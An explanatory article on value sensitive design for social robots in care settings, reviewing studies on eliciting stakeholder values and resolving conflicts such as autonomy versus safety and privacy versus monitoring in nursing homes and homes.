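# Value sensitive design for social robots: agreeing on human values, building them in, and keeping to them under commercial pressure

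## What value sensitive design asks of a social robot's maker

Social robots are robots built mainly to interact with people through speech, movement or expression. Many work in care homes, hospitals and private households, among people who are old, ill or very young. Value sensitive design (VSD) is a method for building technology that accounts for human values throughout the design process. Its founders developed it in the 1990s for computer systems in general, and ethicists and roboticists later applied it to robots. The method requires a maker to find out whom a robot will affect, what those people value, and how each feature of the robot supports or hinders those values.

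### Social robots and what they add to software

ElliQ, from Intuition Robotics, is a tabletop companion for older people that starts conversations itself. Paro, a robot pet shaped like a baby seal, offers company without words. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) gives it as an example of a care robot with a social goal. A third kind of social robot guides people. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) examines plans for a nursing-home robot that receives an assignment, finds a resident, reminds them of a therapy appointment, leads them to the therapy room, keeps contact on the way and hands them over at the door. The hospital robot TUG, which delivers sheets and medication, also moves among people, but it falls outside the definition because conversation is not its job.

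A phone could deliver the same appointment reminder, but a robot comes to the resident, often in front of other people, and brings its cameras and microphones. Its voice also invites an answer and carries across a room. Van Wynsberghe (2016), in *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, points out that people come to trust robots, socialise with them and grow attached to them, and that we normally use such words about other moral agents. She doubts that a robot can be a moral agent, but she thinks the appearance of agency is enough to call for ethical evaluation.

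Proactive prompts, meaning suggestions or conversations that the robot starts unasked, leave the robot to decide when to interrupt, what to propose and whether to try again. In the University of Twente's *Designing robots with care*, Van Wynsberghe asked when a robot should offer medication again to a patient who has refused it. She added that a robot could not persuade the patient to take it. Robots that run on large language models can now try, so somebody must also decide how much persuasion is acceptable.

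Zhong and Schmiedel list deception, emotional attachment and loss of human contact among the harms of socially assistive robots. They also describe a less obvious harm, in which a resident who lets the robot switch on the light every evening gains convenience but may lose mental stimulation and, gradually, some autonomy. This is a plausible example rather than a measured effect, and they also cite studies in which such robots improved older people's mood. A maker therefore has to examine specific features in the specific places where the robot will be used.

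### The origin of the method and its idea of a value

VSD began with a 1992 paper in which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn analysed human and machine agency and what each implies for responsible system design. They ended by calling for evidence about people's moral psychology. Friedman first used the name in a 1996 article. In 1999 she and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they set up a laboratory for the method. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019) recounts this history.

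Friedman, Kahn and Borning give the standard definition of a value in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". They distinguish this from the narrower sense in which a computer has a value of two thousand dollars. The definition is broad, with examples ranging from children and friendship to morning tea. Friedman and Hendry later added an explicit focus on ethics and morality.

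The definition rests on the claim that a product's features make some values easier to realise and others harder, but how people use the product also matters, so neither designers nor users fully control the outcome. For example, a robot that can only announce appointments aloud makes privacy difficult in a shared lounge, even if the staff are discreet.

### Direct and indirect stakeholders

VSD divides the people a robot affects into direct stakeholders, who use or interact with it, and indirect stakeholders, who feel its effects without using it. Friedman and colleagues introduced the second class because designers tend to forget it. Designers of computerised medical records, for example, thought about doctors, nurses and insurers but gave too little thought to patients. For the nursing-home guide, Zhong and Schmiedel counted residents, caregivers and therapists as direct stakeholders,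 and relatives and other staff as indirect ones.

The classes describe roles, so one person can move between them. A daughter who worries at home about her father's safety is an indirect stakeholder, but she becomes a direct one when she visits and the robot speaks to her. Since almost anybody might count as indirectly affected, Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people whom the system affects strongly, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. They want people with limited cognitive competence to be represented in the design by members of their own group or, if that is impossible, by advocates. In a care home, many of the robot's main users will have limited cognitive competence.

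Stakeholders can want conflicting things, and so can a single person. VSD calls such a conflict a value tension. Friedman and colleagues imagine an older person who is happy for a monitoring system to show her family that she has company, but not who the visitor is: "I might have a new friend I don't want them to know about." Her privacy is in tension with the family's wish for reassurance, but a system that reports a visit without identifying the visitor could serve both. Friedman and Hendry prefer the word "tension" to "trade-off" because a designer who expects a trade-off looks only for solutions that sacrifice one value for another.

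### Three investigations of one reminder

Value sensitive design uses conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In the simplest part of its work, the guide robot finds a resident in the lounge at ten to three and tells her that physiotherapy starts at three.

A conceptual investigation relies on definitions and arguments. The maker identifies the stakeholders, lists the likely benefits and harms for each group, and works out which values these affect. The maker then defines each value precisely enough to apply it. Friedman and colleagues define autonomy as the ability to decide, plan and act in ways one thinks will serve one's own goals. By that definition, a reminder supports the autonomy of a resident who has forgotten her appointment but not of one who has decided to skip it, and a third reminder begins to undermine the second resident's autonomy. They define privacy as a claim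 to determine what information about oneself others receive, which a robot can infringe by calling out a resident's appointment across a lounge where everyone can hear. Informed consent requires disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement, and the person must be able to withdraw at any time. A signature on the day of admission does not meet all these requirements for someone whose memory comes and goes.

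In the empirical investigation, researchers use interviews, observation, surveys or experiments to study the people the robot will affect. They should compare what people say with what they do, because a resident may tell a researcher that she likes reminders and then wave the robot away every afternoon. Friedman and colleagues also want researchers to study organisations, including their reward structures and economic incentives. For example, if a care home has to report attendance at therapy, its managers have a reason to prefer a robot that keeps urging residents to go.

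A technical investigation focuses on the machine. One form examines existing technology. Friedman and colleagues compare office video systems that show colleagues as a blur with systems that show them clearly; each strikes a different balance between one person's privacy and the group's awareness of who is present. For the reminder, the maker would ask whether the robot finds the resident by recognising faces along the corridor or by reading a room number from the schedule, and whether it stores her refusals, and for whom. The other form involves designing something new to support a value, such as a robot that says only that it has a message and waits for a sign before giving it. The 2006 chapter advises that people should be able to turn off mechanisms that release information and be confident that they are off, which suits robots particularly well. A software setting may let people turn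 a camera off, but a shutter over it also lets them be confident that it is off.

The three investigations inform one another, in no fixed order, as they did in an early project on web browsers. Friedman and her collaborators started from a definition of informed consent, used it to examine how two browsers had handled cookies between 1995 and 1999, and then built new cookie controls for the Mozilla browser. Their evaluations showed that people who face too many requests for consent grow numb to them and answer by rote. The definition had missed this problem, so the team added minimal distraction as a further criterion. A robot's maker can expect the same problem with prompts, since residents who hear a dozen trivial suggestions a day may well ignore the one about their medication.

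### Care-centred value sensitive design

An investigation of this kind can show that residents value privacy, punctuality and conversation, but it gives no reason to protect one over another. Critics have objected that VSD lacks an ethical theory. Van Wynsberghe answered this objection for care robots with care-centred VSD, which draws its values from care ethics. Care ethics starts from relationships, roles and responsibilities rather than duties or consequences. She grants that another ethical theory could serve the same purpose.

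Van Wynsberghe's four care values follow the care ethicist Joan Tronto, who divides care into stages. Attentiveness means recognising a need, responsibility means taking it on oneself to meet that need, and competence means meeting it well. The fourth value concerns how the person receiving care responds, which shows whether the need has been met and guides what happens next. Van Wynsberghe calls this reciprocity, rather than Tronto's term "responsiveness", to stress that care runs in both directions. A reminder robot that is never late might score well on competence but poorly on reciprocity if it doesn't adjust when someone says "not today".

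The method itself has six steps, which a team can repeat with each new prototype:

1. Describe the care practice before the robot arrives, by visiting the place and reading the relevant literature.
2. Analyse how the four values appear in that practice and who holds which role. The description has to be realistic, so that existing faults show too.
3. Describe the robot: its capabilities, its appearance, how much human input it needs.
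4. Describe the same practice with the robot in it, from observation or, for an early prototype, from its intended use.
5. Compare the two descriptions for changes in roles and responsibilities, in relationships between people, in new dealings between people and robot, and in the care values.
6. Recommend changes to the design or, if the design is already fixed, to the way the robot is introduced and regulated.

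The first two steps matter most for the reminder, though a maker in a hurry will want to skip them. Suppose a caregiver currently fetches the resident and notices on the way that she is limping. A description of the current practice might reveal that the walk is also a check on her health, which a list of the robot's functions would never reveal.

Care-centred VSD covers only social robots that meet two conditions set by van Wynsberghe. The practice must respond to somebody's needs, and the person in need must intentionally take part in a reciprocal interaction. She defines a need as something a person cannot survive or be well without, such as water, as opposed to something they only want, such as beer. A robot that dances for an audience fails the second condition, while a home robot that plays games with its user and responds to their moves can meet it. Van Wynsberghe says that infants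 and people in a coma deserve care but cannot reciprocate in her sense. The same seems true of some people with advanced dementia, and it is unclear how far the method applies to them.

A robot may still have a role in care where a human relationship is at stake. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe distinguish the parts of an activity that aim at an outside result from the parts done for their own sake. They hold that staff may, with prudence, delegate the first kind to a robot. Telling a resident the time of her appointment is an example of the first kind. Encouraging her when she is afraid of the exercises seems to be the second, and a talkative robot can switch between the two within a sentence.

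Care-centred VSD gives a robot's maker a sound list of questions but still very little precedent for answering them. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* reports that its authors knew of no empirical study that had followed van Wynsberghe's widely acclaimed method. Landuyt, in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a Delft thesis completed in January 2026, likewise describes it as a theoretical model in need of practical tools. *Expanding Care-Centered Value Sensitive Design* argues that the method attends almost exclusively to care values and neglects those raised by the robot's artificial intelligence, such as fairness and explicability.

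### What people value, what they ought to value, and what a company will pay for

Discussions of robots and values often treat three questions as one: what people value, what they ought to value, and what a company will pay for. The first is a question of fact that research can answer. The second needs an argument because, as Friedman and colleagues themselves warn, an "ought" does not follow from an "is". The third is also a question of fact, but it concerns the company's budget.

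Three studies that Zhong and Schmiedel review show how much people can disagree about a single value, autonomy. The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper argued that autonomy should come before every other value in robots for older people living at home. In focus groups about conflicts between values, older people and their carers also put autonomy first, except where safety was at risk. Kim and colleagues asked experts from the care-service and robot industries to rank the social values of care robots, and the experts placed technological innovation near the top and autonomy lower down. These experts were not setting prices, and they ranked costs low as well. Still, a maker who consulted only them would build a different robot from one who had listened to the focus groups.

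The third question is most pressing when the buyer and the user are different people. The nursing-home guide has two aims, to improve residents' quality of life by getting them to therapy on time and to reduce the staff's workload. The home pays, and it can budget for the second aim much more easily than the first. Friedman and Hendry ask designers to record the values of a project's sponsors, their own values and those of the other stakeholders separately, which at least prevents a sponsor's priorities from being mistaken for the residents' wishes. Friedman and colleagues concede that human values may conflict with economic objectives. They argue that designers can then use VSD to show an alternative design, so that nobody can defend the harmful one as the only reasonable choice. That helps the people arguing for change, but it does not oblige any company to build the alternative.

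Keeping the questions separate gives the maker an order of work. The maker first finds out what the people affected value, and then decides, with reasons, which claims should prevail where they conflict. The organisations that build, buy and run the robot have to agree on the result before engineers can translate it into behaviour, for instance with a value hierarchy, a chart that leads from a value through norms to testable requirements. Until then, the maker cannot tell what the values will cost or where revenue depends on ignoring them. A public commitment should wait until the maker has faced that cost, because a promise made earlier is easy to make and easy to drop. Outside checking comes last, since an inspector needs a definite promise to check. The team will still have to revisit earlier steps. If residents in a trial start hiding from the robot, for example, the team has to ask again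 what they value.

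## Finding out what the people affected value

To find out what people value in a social robot, a maker has to decide whom to ask and how, hold the sessions, turn the answers into a list of values and check the list. Zhong and Schmiedel did most of this at a Swiss nursing home for the guide robot that escorts residents to therapy. Their September 2025 study is small, but they describe their procedure in enough detail for another team to repeat or criticize it. Other researchers have made different choices, and their results suggest that the way they ask affects which values they find.

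### Deciding whom to ask

Zhong and Schmiedel worked out their stakeholder groups before they approached anyone, then recruited 23 people (five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders). They invited the residents and bystanders after an information session about the project, and a contact person at the home found everyone else. Both routes probably favoured people who were already open to a robot. Residents who come to a talk about one are likely to be more curious, and perhaps healthier, than those who stay in their rooms, and a contact person may think first of colleagues who like new technology. Any team will face this problem and should at least record how it found each participant and who declined.

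Including relatives changed the findings, even though there were only three of them. Residents seemed willing to let the robot know about their hobbies and former jobs so that it could make small talk, but all three relatives disliked the idea of giving it information about the family. A team that had spoken only to residents could easily have given the robot the names of grandchildren without learning that anyone minded.

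The people who build the robot belong on the list too. In *Integrating Roboticist Values into a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Humanoid Robots* (2016), Cheon and Su analysed 27 interviews with pioneers of humanoid robotics, drawn from an oral history archive of more than 90 roboticists. The interviews dealt mainly with careers and motives, and included very little talk of values or ethics. Safety came up far more often than reliability, transparency or human dignity, and usually meant not physically hurting the user. Seventeen of the 27 had stumbled or drifted into robotics from other work, and many saw humanoids as a way to study human movement, language or intelligence. That curiosity is itself a value, and it could lead a team to make a robot more human-like than its users need.

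Cheon and Su admit that oral histories may leave out personal philosophies, so the roboticists' silence about their values is weak evidence that they have none. The narrow meaning the roboticists gave to safety is more useful for a maker to know, because people in a care home use the word more broadly. A maker can ask its own engineers and the residents the same interview questions and compare the answers.

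### Open questions and lists of values

An open question, such as "What matters to you when somebody fetches you for therapy?", lets people answer in their own terms and raise things the researcher had not thought of. But the answers are hard to compare, and people often leave out what they take for granted. A fixed list of values makes answers comparable and reminds people of values they might not name unprompted, but it influences what they say.

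Zhong and Schmiedel asked open questions first and then used value cards. The interviewer went through the robot's six tasks, from receiving the assignment to handing the resident over at the therapy room, and asked what was important in each, both today and in a future with the robot. Participants then received 14 cards, each naming and defining a value, and chose the three most important for each task, giving their reasons. The values were autonomy, calmness, empathy, competence, courtesy, curiosity, fairness, helpfulness, privacy, respect, responsibility, safety, trust and wellbeing. Zhong and Schmiedel took them from care-centred VSD, the general VSD literature, a charter of values in healthcare and a framework for AI systems, merging near-duplicates and dropping values that seemed irrelevant, such as environmental sustainability. They piloted the questions, and each interview lasted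 30 to 45 minutes.

The open questions came first, so the cards could not influence those answers, but the wording of the cards probably influenced the choices that followed. The competence card, for instance, described the ability to act to meet the needs of others, which a care robot seems to need for almost any task. Competence was the value mentioned most often. Zhong and Schmiedel also treat the repeated selection of every card as support for their list. But anyone who completed the exercise made 18 choices from 14 cards, so it would have been surprising if a card had gone unused.

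The reasons people gave for their choices are better evidence of what they value than the choices themselves. The trust card defined trust as a firm belief that a person or thing is reliable. One resident pointed to it and explained that whatever people told the robot should stay confidential, which the definition did not mention.

A maker without time to compile a list of values can start from a ready-made one. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) present the HRI Value Compass, a web tool for researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI). They searched four databases for work on social robots in healthcare, education and private homes, and narrowed 2,079 records to 43 papers. From these they drew 24 topics under nine values. Six experts in the ethics and philosophy of technology then revised the list in two focus groups, which left 26 topics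 under eight values: agency, autonomy, connectedness, dignity, equity, privacy, virtue and welfare. Each topic counts as positive or negative. Under connectedness, for example, companionship is positive, while "social substitute", the risk that the robot replaces human company, is negative.

The tool asks users to describe who will use the robot, where and for how long. It then leads them through the topics with questions and references to the literature. In a pilot, 20 researchers and students each applied it to two invented scenarios. On a five-point scale, they gave it 4.10 for making them think about parts of a scenario they had not considered, but only 2.90 for whether they would use it in their own studies. They also reported a high mental load. The pilot had no comparison group working without the tool, so it does not show whether the tool helped users find more values.

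No residents, patients, parents or children helped to compile the Compass, and Abbo and colleagues acknowledge that its sources and experts were mainly Western. It has no entry for calmness or for collaboration between robot and staff, both of which mattered to people at the nursing home. It does cover bias in algorithms and the sale of personal data, which residents are unlikely to bring up unprompted. A team can therefore use the Compass to prepare questions, but still has to put them to the people affected.

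Another method combines a printed list with free discussion. For *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues held workshops at the University of Cambridge about robots that coach people in mental wellbeing. The 22 participants were six visitors to a science festival, 12 people at a conference for women in computer science, and four academics interested in the history and philosophy of science. Each filled in the Social Robot Co-Design Canvas on Ethics, a sheet that covers physical safety, data security, transparency, equality across users, emotional consideration and behaviour enforcement. They then discussed the issues with a researcher or in a group.

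Axelsson and colleagues sorted the results into four questions: whether the robot is safe and how anyone can know, who it is built for and with, who owns it and its data, and why a robot is needed at all. Safety was bound to come up because the sheet covers it. But the sheet has no heading for why a robot is needed, and the discussion of ownership went well beyond data security. The academics ruled out a robot whose data an employer could see, and they worried about having to "perform a type of wellness" at work. Answers this far from the printed headings are a good sign that the list did not restrict the discussion.

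### Interviews, groups and a robot to react to

Interviews are private, which matters if people want to complain about their care or their colleagues. In a focus group, people can react to one another, and disagreements come into the open. Zhong and Schmiedel added two 90-minute focus groups to their interviews. In one, five care staff, three therapists and a bystander discussed the benefits and difficulties they expected. In the other, three residents, accompanied by a member of the care staff, watched a real robot act out parts of the escort and talked about what they liked.

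Confident speakers can dominate a group. Abbo and colleagues therefore had their experts write down their thoughts alone before any discussion, and Axelsson and colleagues had each participant fill in a separate canvas. Both methods take little effort and would work in a care home, though some residents would need help with the writing. Whether to record the sessions is a harder choice. Zhong and Schmiedel recorded theirs, so they could go back to people's exact words. Axelsson and colleagues recorded nothing, so that participants would not feel observed, and relied on the canvases and their own notes. Their participants may have spoken more freely, but nobody can check the analysis against a transcript.

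Few people have lived with a social robot, so researchers have to give participants something to react to. The simplest option is to describe a robot. In *Is it always watching?* (2025), a study of privacy and security concerns about robots in the home, interviewers presented the specification of a prototype and asked participants what they would want to know before deciding whether to have it. People can answer that question about a robot they have never seen, because they don't have to predict how they would feel about it.

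A story is more vivid but can suggest answers to participants. *Value Elicitation for a Socially Assistive Robot Addressing Social Anxiety* (Poprcova, Lefter and colleagues, 2025) reports a 70-minute workshop with eight academic researchers, most of whom worked on technology for mental healthcare. The participants read about Tim, a shy doctoral student who rehearses conversations with a robot. In two groups of four, they wrote down risks, benefits and design ideas and marked the ones they found most important. In the story, the robot adapts to Tim's anxiety, he feels safe with it, and he worries that people will notice his rehearsed manner. The participants' ideas included an adaptive exposure programme, the safety of private practice, and the risk of becoming "less able to act naturally". The results don't show whether the participants would have had these ideas without the story. A second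 group with a different story would show which ideas depended on Tim's story.

A real robot prompts reactions that a story cannot. At the science festival, visitors did a short exercise with either a child-like robot 90 centimetres tall or a toy-like one less than half that height. They talked about the small robot's cute face and a disturbing lack of eye contact, and one felt that the taller robot "looked down on me". The academics, who had seen only a video, were the most critical of using a robot at all. The groups differed in too many other ways to prove that seeing a live robot made the difference. Still, a charming robot may well distract people from asking whether they want it, so a maker would do well to discuss that with them before the demonstration.

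A demonstration can also lead people to focus on whether the machine works. *Public Evaluation on Potential Social Impacts of Fully Autonomous Cybernetic Avatars* (2025) reports a survey of 2,285 visitors to a large robot event, of whom 333 took part in a demonstration of robots doing physical tasks without human control. Respondents mainly doubted whether the robots could complete their tasks reliably, and were less concerned about cost and human-like interaction. Views on cost might change with longer use, according to the study.

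### What surveys can add

Large surveys mostly ask the simpler question of whether people would accept a robot, and where. Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Cybernetic Avatars in the service sector*, asked 1,001 residents of Dubai about customer-service robots that combine their own abilities with remote control by a person. Asked to imagine an ideal future society for the city, 67.3 per cent agreed that it would include such robots. Support was higher for shopping malls, airports and museums than for healthcare settings. About 85 per cent of the sample already had a positive general view of robots, which may have raised these figures.

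The averages hide large differences. About half the respondents accepted robots that look almost exactly like people, but the figure was 69.4 per cent among Emiratis and 33.3 per cent in a group that included people from the Philippines, China and Japan. The setting also matters. Animal-like robots were the least popular design, with 39 per cent in favour, but the robot seal Paro was designed for company and comfort, not for a service desk. The Dubai results are a poor guide to what nursing home residents would want, although the World Economic Forum's *How can we design social robots* (2026) presents them as public perceptions of social robots in general.

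Other recent surveys also suggest that people are reluctant to have robots provide care. Prolific North's *Keep robots out of schools and hospitals* (2026) reports a global study by the technology company Hexagon in which people wanted robots in warehouses and factories but not in hospitals or schools. *People are warming up to robots at work* (Hale, 2026) describes growing support for workplace robots but low trust in them for caregiving. People may be more open to robots at home. Almost half of people in Germany can imagine using a humanlike robot in the household, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Fast jeder Zweite will Roboter im Haushalt helfen lassen* (2026), though that figure comes from Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, which has an interest in the market.

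A maker can use such figures to predict where it will meet resistance and to decide which communities to include in its interviews. But it cannot tell from them what people mean by their answers. For example, someone who says yes to a robot at home may still refuse to have it in the bedroom.

### From answers to a list of values

Interview transcripts consist mostly of remarks about doors, corridors and tones of voice, so researchers have to infer people's values from them. They attach a short label, called a code, to each relevant passage and then merge codes with similar meanings. Zhong and Schmiedel began with 315 codes and ended with 104. For example, they merged "Getting to the therapy room without accidents" with a code about guiding people safely, and called the result "Protecting resident from danger on the way to the therapy room".

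They then linked the codes to values. When a participant had chosen a card, the researchers used that value. For open answers, they looked for a match on their list and added a new value if nothing fitted. A colleague independently assigned values to all 315 original codes, and the team discussed any disagreements. This makes the result less dependent on one person's interpretation, though readers could judge it better if they knew how often the two sets of assignments matched before the discussion. As a further check, a maker can show the list to the participants and ask whether they recognise their values in it.

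The study identified 22 values, the 14 on the cards and eight more: care, collaboration, efficiency, enjoyment, individuality, perceived control, humour and mindfulness. A bystander proposed humour and a caregiver proposed mindfulness. The researchers derived the other six from what people said. For instance, some participants wanted the robot to refer to a resident's life story in small talk and linked this to the curiosity card. The researchers also coded it as individuality, meaning attention to each person's needs and preferences. Individuality became the second most frequently mentioned value, but that rank depends partly on the coders' judgement.

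How often people mention a value is a poor measure of its importance. Competence, individuality, trust and safety came up most often and autonomy much less, so a maker that ranked the values by number of mentions would have put autonomy near the bottom. Zhong and Schmiedel give a likely reason, which is that safety matters throughout the escort, whereas autonomy arises mainly when a resident refuses to go. Yet when the groups discussed a refusal, they all agreed that the resident's decision should prevail.

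Researchers also need enough material to code. In the social anxiety workshop, Poprcova and colleagues derived two values, meaningful feedback and acceptance, from a single note that read "Is robot feedback even good?" An interviewer could have asked the note's writer what "good" meant.

### What each group meant by safety, autonomy and privacy

A list of 22 words is of limited use to an engineer, because groups that choose the same word may want different things from the robot. The table gives the main points that Zhong and Schmiedel report for each group. Every group also feared that residents might fall on the way to therapy.

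| Group | Safety | Autonomy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | The robot overtakes on the left, adjusts its speed and gives a signal | Residents choose which of its services to use and whether to walk back alone | It knocks or asks before entering and keeps conversations confidential |
| Caregivers | It reassures residents and calls staff when something goes wrong | Residents may refuse therapy after some encouragement, but some should not walk back alone | It avoids family and health as topics in the corridor, but tells staff how a resident is doing |
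| Therapists | It offers support to a resident who feels dizzy | Residents may refuse after some encouragement, and the therapist hears about it | One therapist would deny it access to health information |
| Relatives | It sounds confident and makes residents feel secure | It should "motivate but not decide" | It has no access to information about the family |
| Bystanders | They shared the general fear of falls | Residents may refuse after some encouragement | It uses only what a resident has told it in conversation |

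Safety included psychological safety as well as protection from injury. Caregivers, therapists and relatives wanted the robot to reassure residents that it would accompany them and knew the way. The residents' request about overtaking concerns both kinds of safety, because a robot that appears suddenly from behind could frighten a frail person and cause a fall. The request is also precise enough for an engineer to test, and a team would be unlikely to think of it without consulting residents.

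On autonomy, everyone accepted that a resident could refuse therapy, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to encourage the person first. Therapists said they usually try at least twice themselves. Residents were more concerned with how much of the robot's help to accept. They wanted a say in whether it should only remind them of therapy or also walk with them, and two gave reasons for going back to their rooms alone. Caregivers worried about residents walking back alone, so autonomy and safety conflict here. Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot should negotiate, accept the resident's decision and notify staff.

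People used "privacy" to mean control over information, over access to their rooms and over their contact with others. One resident was content if the robot knocked, explained itself and came in, while another insisted that it wait for permission. A third did not want to deal with it every day. A design team that thought of privacy only as data protection would have missed the concerns about rooms and contact. The groups disagreed even about information. Caregivers generally accepted that conversations should be confidential but made an exception for a resident's physical and mental condition, which residents might well consider the most private subject.

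The groups also differed on respect. Residents associated it with the robot accepting their decisions. Two relatives thought the robot should politely show some authority, because residents might otherwise not follow it.

### How the results can mislead

Small samples are normal in this kind of research and work well for discovering what people might care about, but they cannot show how common a view is. "All relatives" in the nursing-home study means three people from one home in Switzerland, so a maker should report such findings as numbers of people. Researchers often defend a small sample by saying they reached saturation, the point at which further data add nothing new. Abbo and colleagues say this of focus groups with six experts. It may be true of experts like these, but it is weak evidence about the nurses and patients they did not ask.

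A list of values can influence the results twice, first when participants choose from it and again when researchers use it to interpret open answers. The eight additions at the nursing home suggest that the cards did not determine all the answers. For a stricter test, a team can code the open answers without the list and count them separately. If a value appears only after participants have seen its card, they may have chosen it just to be agreeable.

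The member of care staff in the residents' focus group may have made the session safer and more comfortable, but may also have made residents less willing to speak freely. Residents depend on care staff every day, and some of the questions directly concerned staff, such as what the robot should report and how hard it should press someone who refuses. Zhong and Schmiedel also interviewed residents, and a team that uses both methods can compare the answers. If residents object to reporting in interviews but don't mention it in the group, the presence of others probably kept them quiet. An advocate from outside the home could support residents without putting the same pressure on them.

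People who have never lived with a robot tend to reason from films or from human carers. One festival visitor mentioned the risk of "getting attacked by the robot", and Axelsson and colleagues suspected media influence. At the nursing home, a resident preferred to return alone so as not to "burden" the robot, as if it could get tired. Such remarks reflect the speaker's manners or fears but are weak grounds for a design requirement. The remedy is to ask again after some weeks of use, when the novelty has worn off and people know what the robot does. Zhong and Schmiedel also call for longer studies, since values and their order of priority may change.

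A missing group is the hardest gap to notice, because there are no odd answers to reveal it. Poprcova and colleagues set out to design for people with social anxiety but left involving them to a later study. In nursing homes, people with advanced dementia are the most likely to be missing. Few of them could compare 14 abstract definitions and explain why they chose three. Yet the caregivers who opposed unaccompanied walks were thinking of residents who cannot judge danger, and those residents are the least able to speak for themselves in an interview. Zhong and Schmiedel cite two earlier studies of robots in dementia care. Wangmo and colleagues consulted only researchers and professionals, while Hung and colleagues also included older adults and families.

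Relatives and staff can speak for someone with dementia, but they have interests of their own, as the disagreements over privacy and authority show. To supplement what they say, a researcher can watch over several days whether the person follows the robot willingly, turns away or becomes tense, and whether the person reacts the same way to a human escort. These reactions are ambiguous, so the team should record them as observations rather than as the person's stated values. If it has neither observed nor consulted these residents, it should leave their row in the table empty instead of filling it with the caregivers' answers.

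## Settling conflicts between values

Values on the same list can conflict. When a resident would rather stay in the lounge than go to physiotherapy, the guide robot can respect her autonomy by leaving her alone, but trying again may be better for her health. Designers can redesign the robot, rank the values, let people veto what they strongly oppose, or turn the values into numbers. Each method produces a decision, but critics doubt that VSD can justify it.

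### Three conflicts at the nursing home

The groups in Zhong and Schmiedel's nursing-home study ranked a resident's autonomy above care when they let her refusal of therapy stand, since most of them saw attendance as part of caring for her. Caregivers and therapists wanted to be told of a refusal so that they could step in, which means staff may still try to get her to attend after the robot has stopped trying.

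The groups still disagreed about unaccompanied walks back from therapy. One caregiver said that "in this case, safety comes first". Staff also have to search for residents who go missing, which leaves less time to care for everyone else. Zhong and Schmiedel distinguish negative autonomy, the freedom to decide without even well-meant interference, from incapacitated autonomy, where a person lacks the mental or physical abilities to decide soundly. The residents were claiming negative autonomy, while the caregiver was worried about incapacitated autonomy, so the two sides may have had different people in mind.

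All groups wanted the robot to talk about things that interest the resident, but all feared that it would reveal private information, and they ranked privacy higher. Their reasons were the risk of a data breach and a lack of trust in the robot's abilities, so this ranking might change if a robot proved discreet. The relatives would be harder to persuade. Zhong and Schmiedel think they also disliked losing control over information about themselves, and a more discreet robot would not remove that objection.

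### A camera in the bathroom

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, presented 22 caregivers and 25 nurses and other medical staff with a sharper conflict. The team was developing Dori, a home robot that looks like a teddy bear and has a camera. In their scenario, Mr A has nearly fallen twice. He leaves the bathroom door open so that the robot can monitor him, but he does not want it to watch him undress.

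Participants rated whether the robot should stop filming as soon as an older person asks, on a seven-point scale where seven meant "immediately". Medical staff averaged 5.28 and caregivers 3.82. Caregivers were also more inclined to see observation as treatment rather than an injury to dignity (6.05 versus 4.88), and they gave fall detection more weight relative to privacy (6.41 versus 5.48). Kim and colleagues suggest that caregivers regard watching and recording as part of their job, like giving medication.

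The caregivers also disagreed among themselves. Their answers about stopping the camera had a variance of 5.33. Answers spread evenly over all seven points would have a variance of only 4, so many caregivers must have chosen numbers near the two ends. (The paper calls the figure a standard deviation, but a standard deviation that large is impossible on a seven-point scale, and the paper's test statistics fit a variance.) The evidence for a gap between the two professions is weaker than it looks, because Kim and colleagues asked six questions about this scenario and none of the differences would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for six tests.

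The team changed what the robot keeps instead of choosing between the groups. Software called MediaPipe Pose locates 33 points on the body in each camera image, and Dori uses 17 of them to work out how the person's joints are moving. It can then record that a fall happened without storing a picture. In a demonstration, the joint angles distinguished a sudden fall from sitting down, but the team had not yet tested Dori in anyone's home.

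The redesign deals well with storage because it keeps no pictures that could leak. But Mr A objected to being watched, and the robot still has to point a camera at him to find his joints. Dori even turns to keep his pelvis in the centre of the frame. A pressure-sensitive floor might come closer to what he asked for.

Kim and colleagues based Dori's ethical settings on caregivers' judgments because the robot takes over part of their work. If the user says "Turn off the camera", Dori explains why monitoring is necessary and complies only if the user repeats the request. During a task that assists the caregiver, it may ask the user to confirm up to three times. The team consulted no older people and assumed that they would share their families' goals, although its own scenario describes a man who disagrees with his caregivers. The German Ethics Council cites a representative survey in which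 three quarters of respondents approved of a robot that reminds people to take their medicine, but approval fell as tasks became more intimate, which makes it risky to guess what users want in the bathroom.

### Redesign that serves both values

Zhong and Schmiedel propose redesigns for the nursing home too. To reconcile privacy with friendly conversation, the robot would talk about current events, discuss personal matters only if the resident raised them, and change the subject when she mentioned her family. This follows a bystander's and a relative's suggestion that the robot learn about residents by talking to them rather than from a file. "I am prepared to disclose what I tell," the bystander said. If a resident refused therapy, the robot would explain its benefits so that she could decide with better information, and then accept her answer.

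A good redesign avoids the need to rank values, so a team should look for one first. But a redesign can also move the conflict somewhere less visible. Under Zhong and Schmiedel's proposal for the walk back, for example, the resident may go alone, but staff learn of it at once and can go after her, which may be what she wanted to avoid.

Their proposals also conflict with each other. The robot would need a resident's consent before telling caregivers that she feels unwell, but it would report a refusal of therapy without asking her. Suppose she tells the robot that she isn't going because her hip hurts. The robot could report the refusal and withhold the reason, but then the therapist would lack the most important fact. A team can find such cases by showing the redesign to each group again and asking what that group would still have to give up.

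### A fixed priority

Redesign cannot resolve every conflict between values, but a team can decide in advance which value takes priority. In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Sorell and Draper (2014) name six values for companion robots in older people's homes: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. They give autonomy priority over the other five and define it as being able to set goals in life and choose how to achieve them.

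They argue that older people should have the same freedom as middle-aged adults, who are normally allowed to take risks and live with the consequences. Stiff joints and a worsening memory do not by themselves remove the ability to decide. Someone who prefers a week of bruises to sitting still or using a walking frame should therefore be able to switch off the robot's prompts about the frame.

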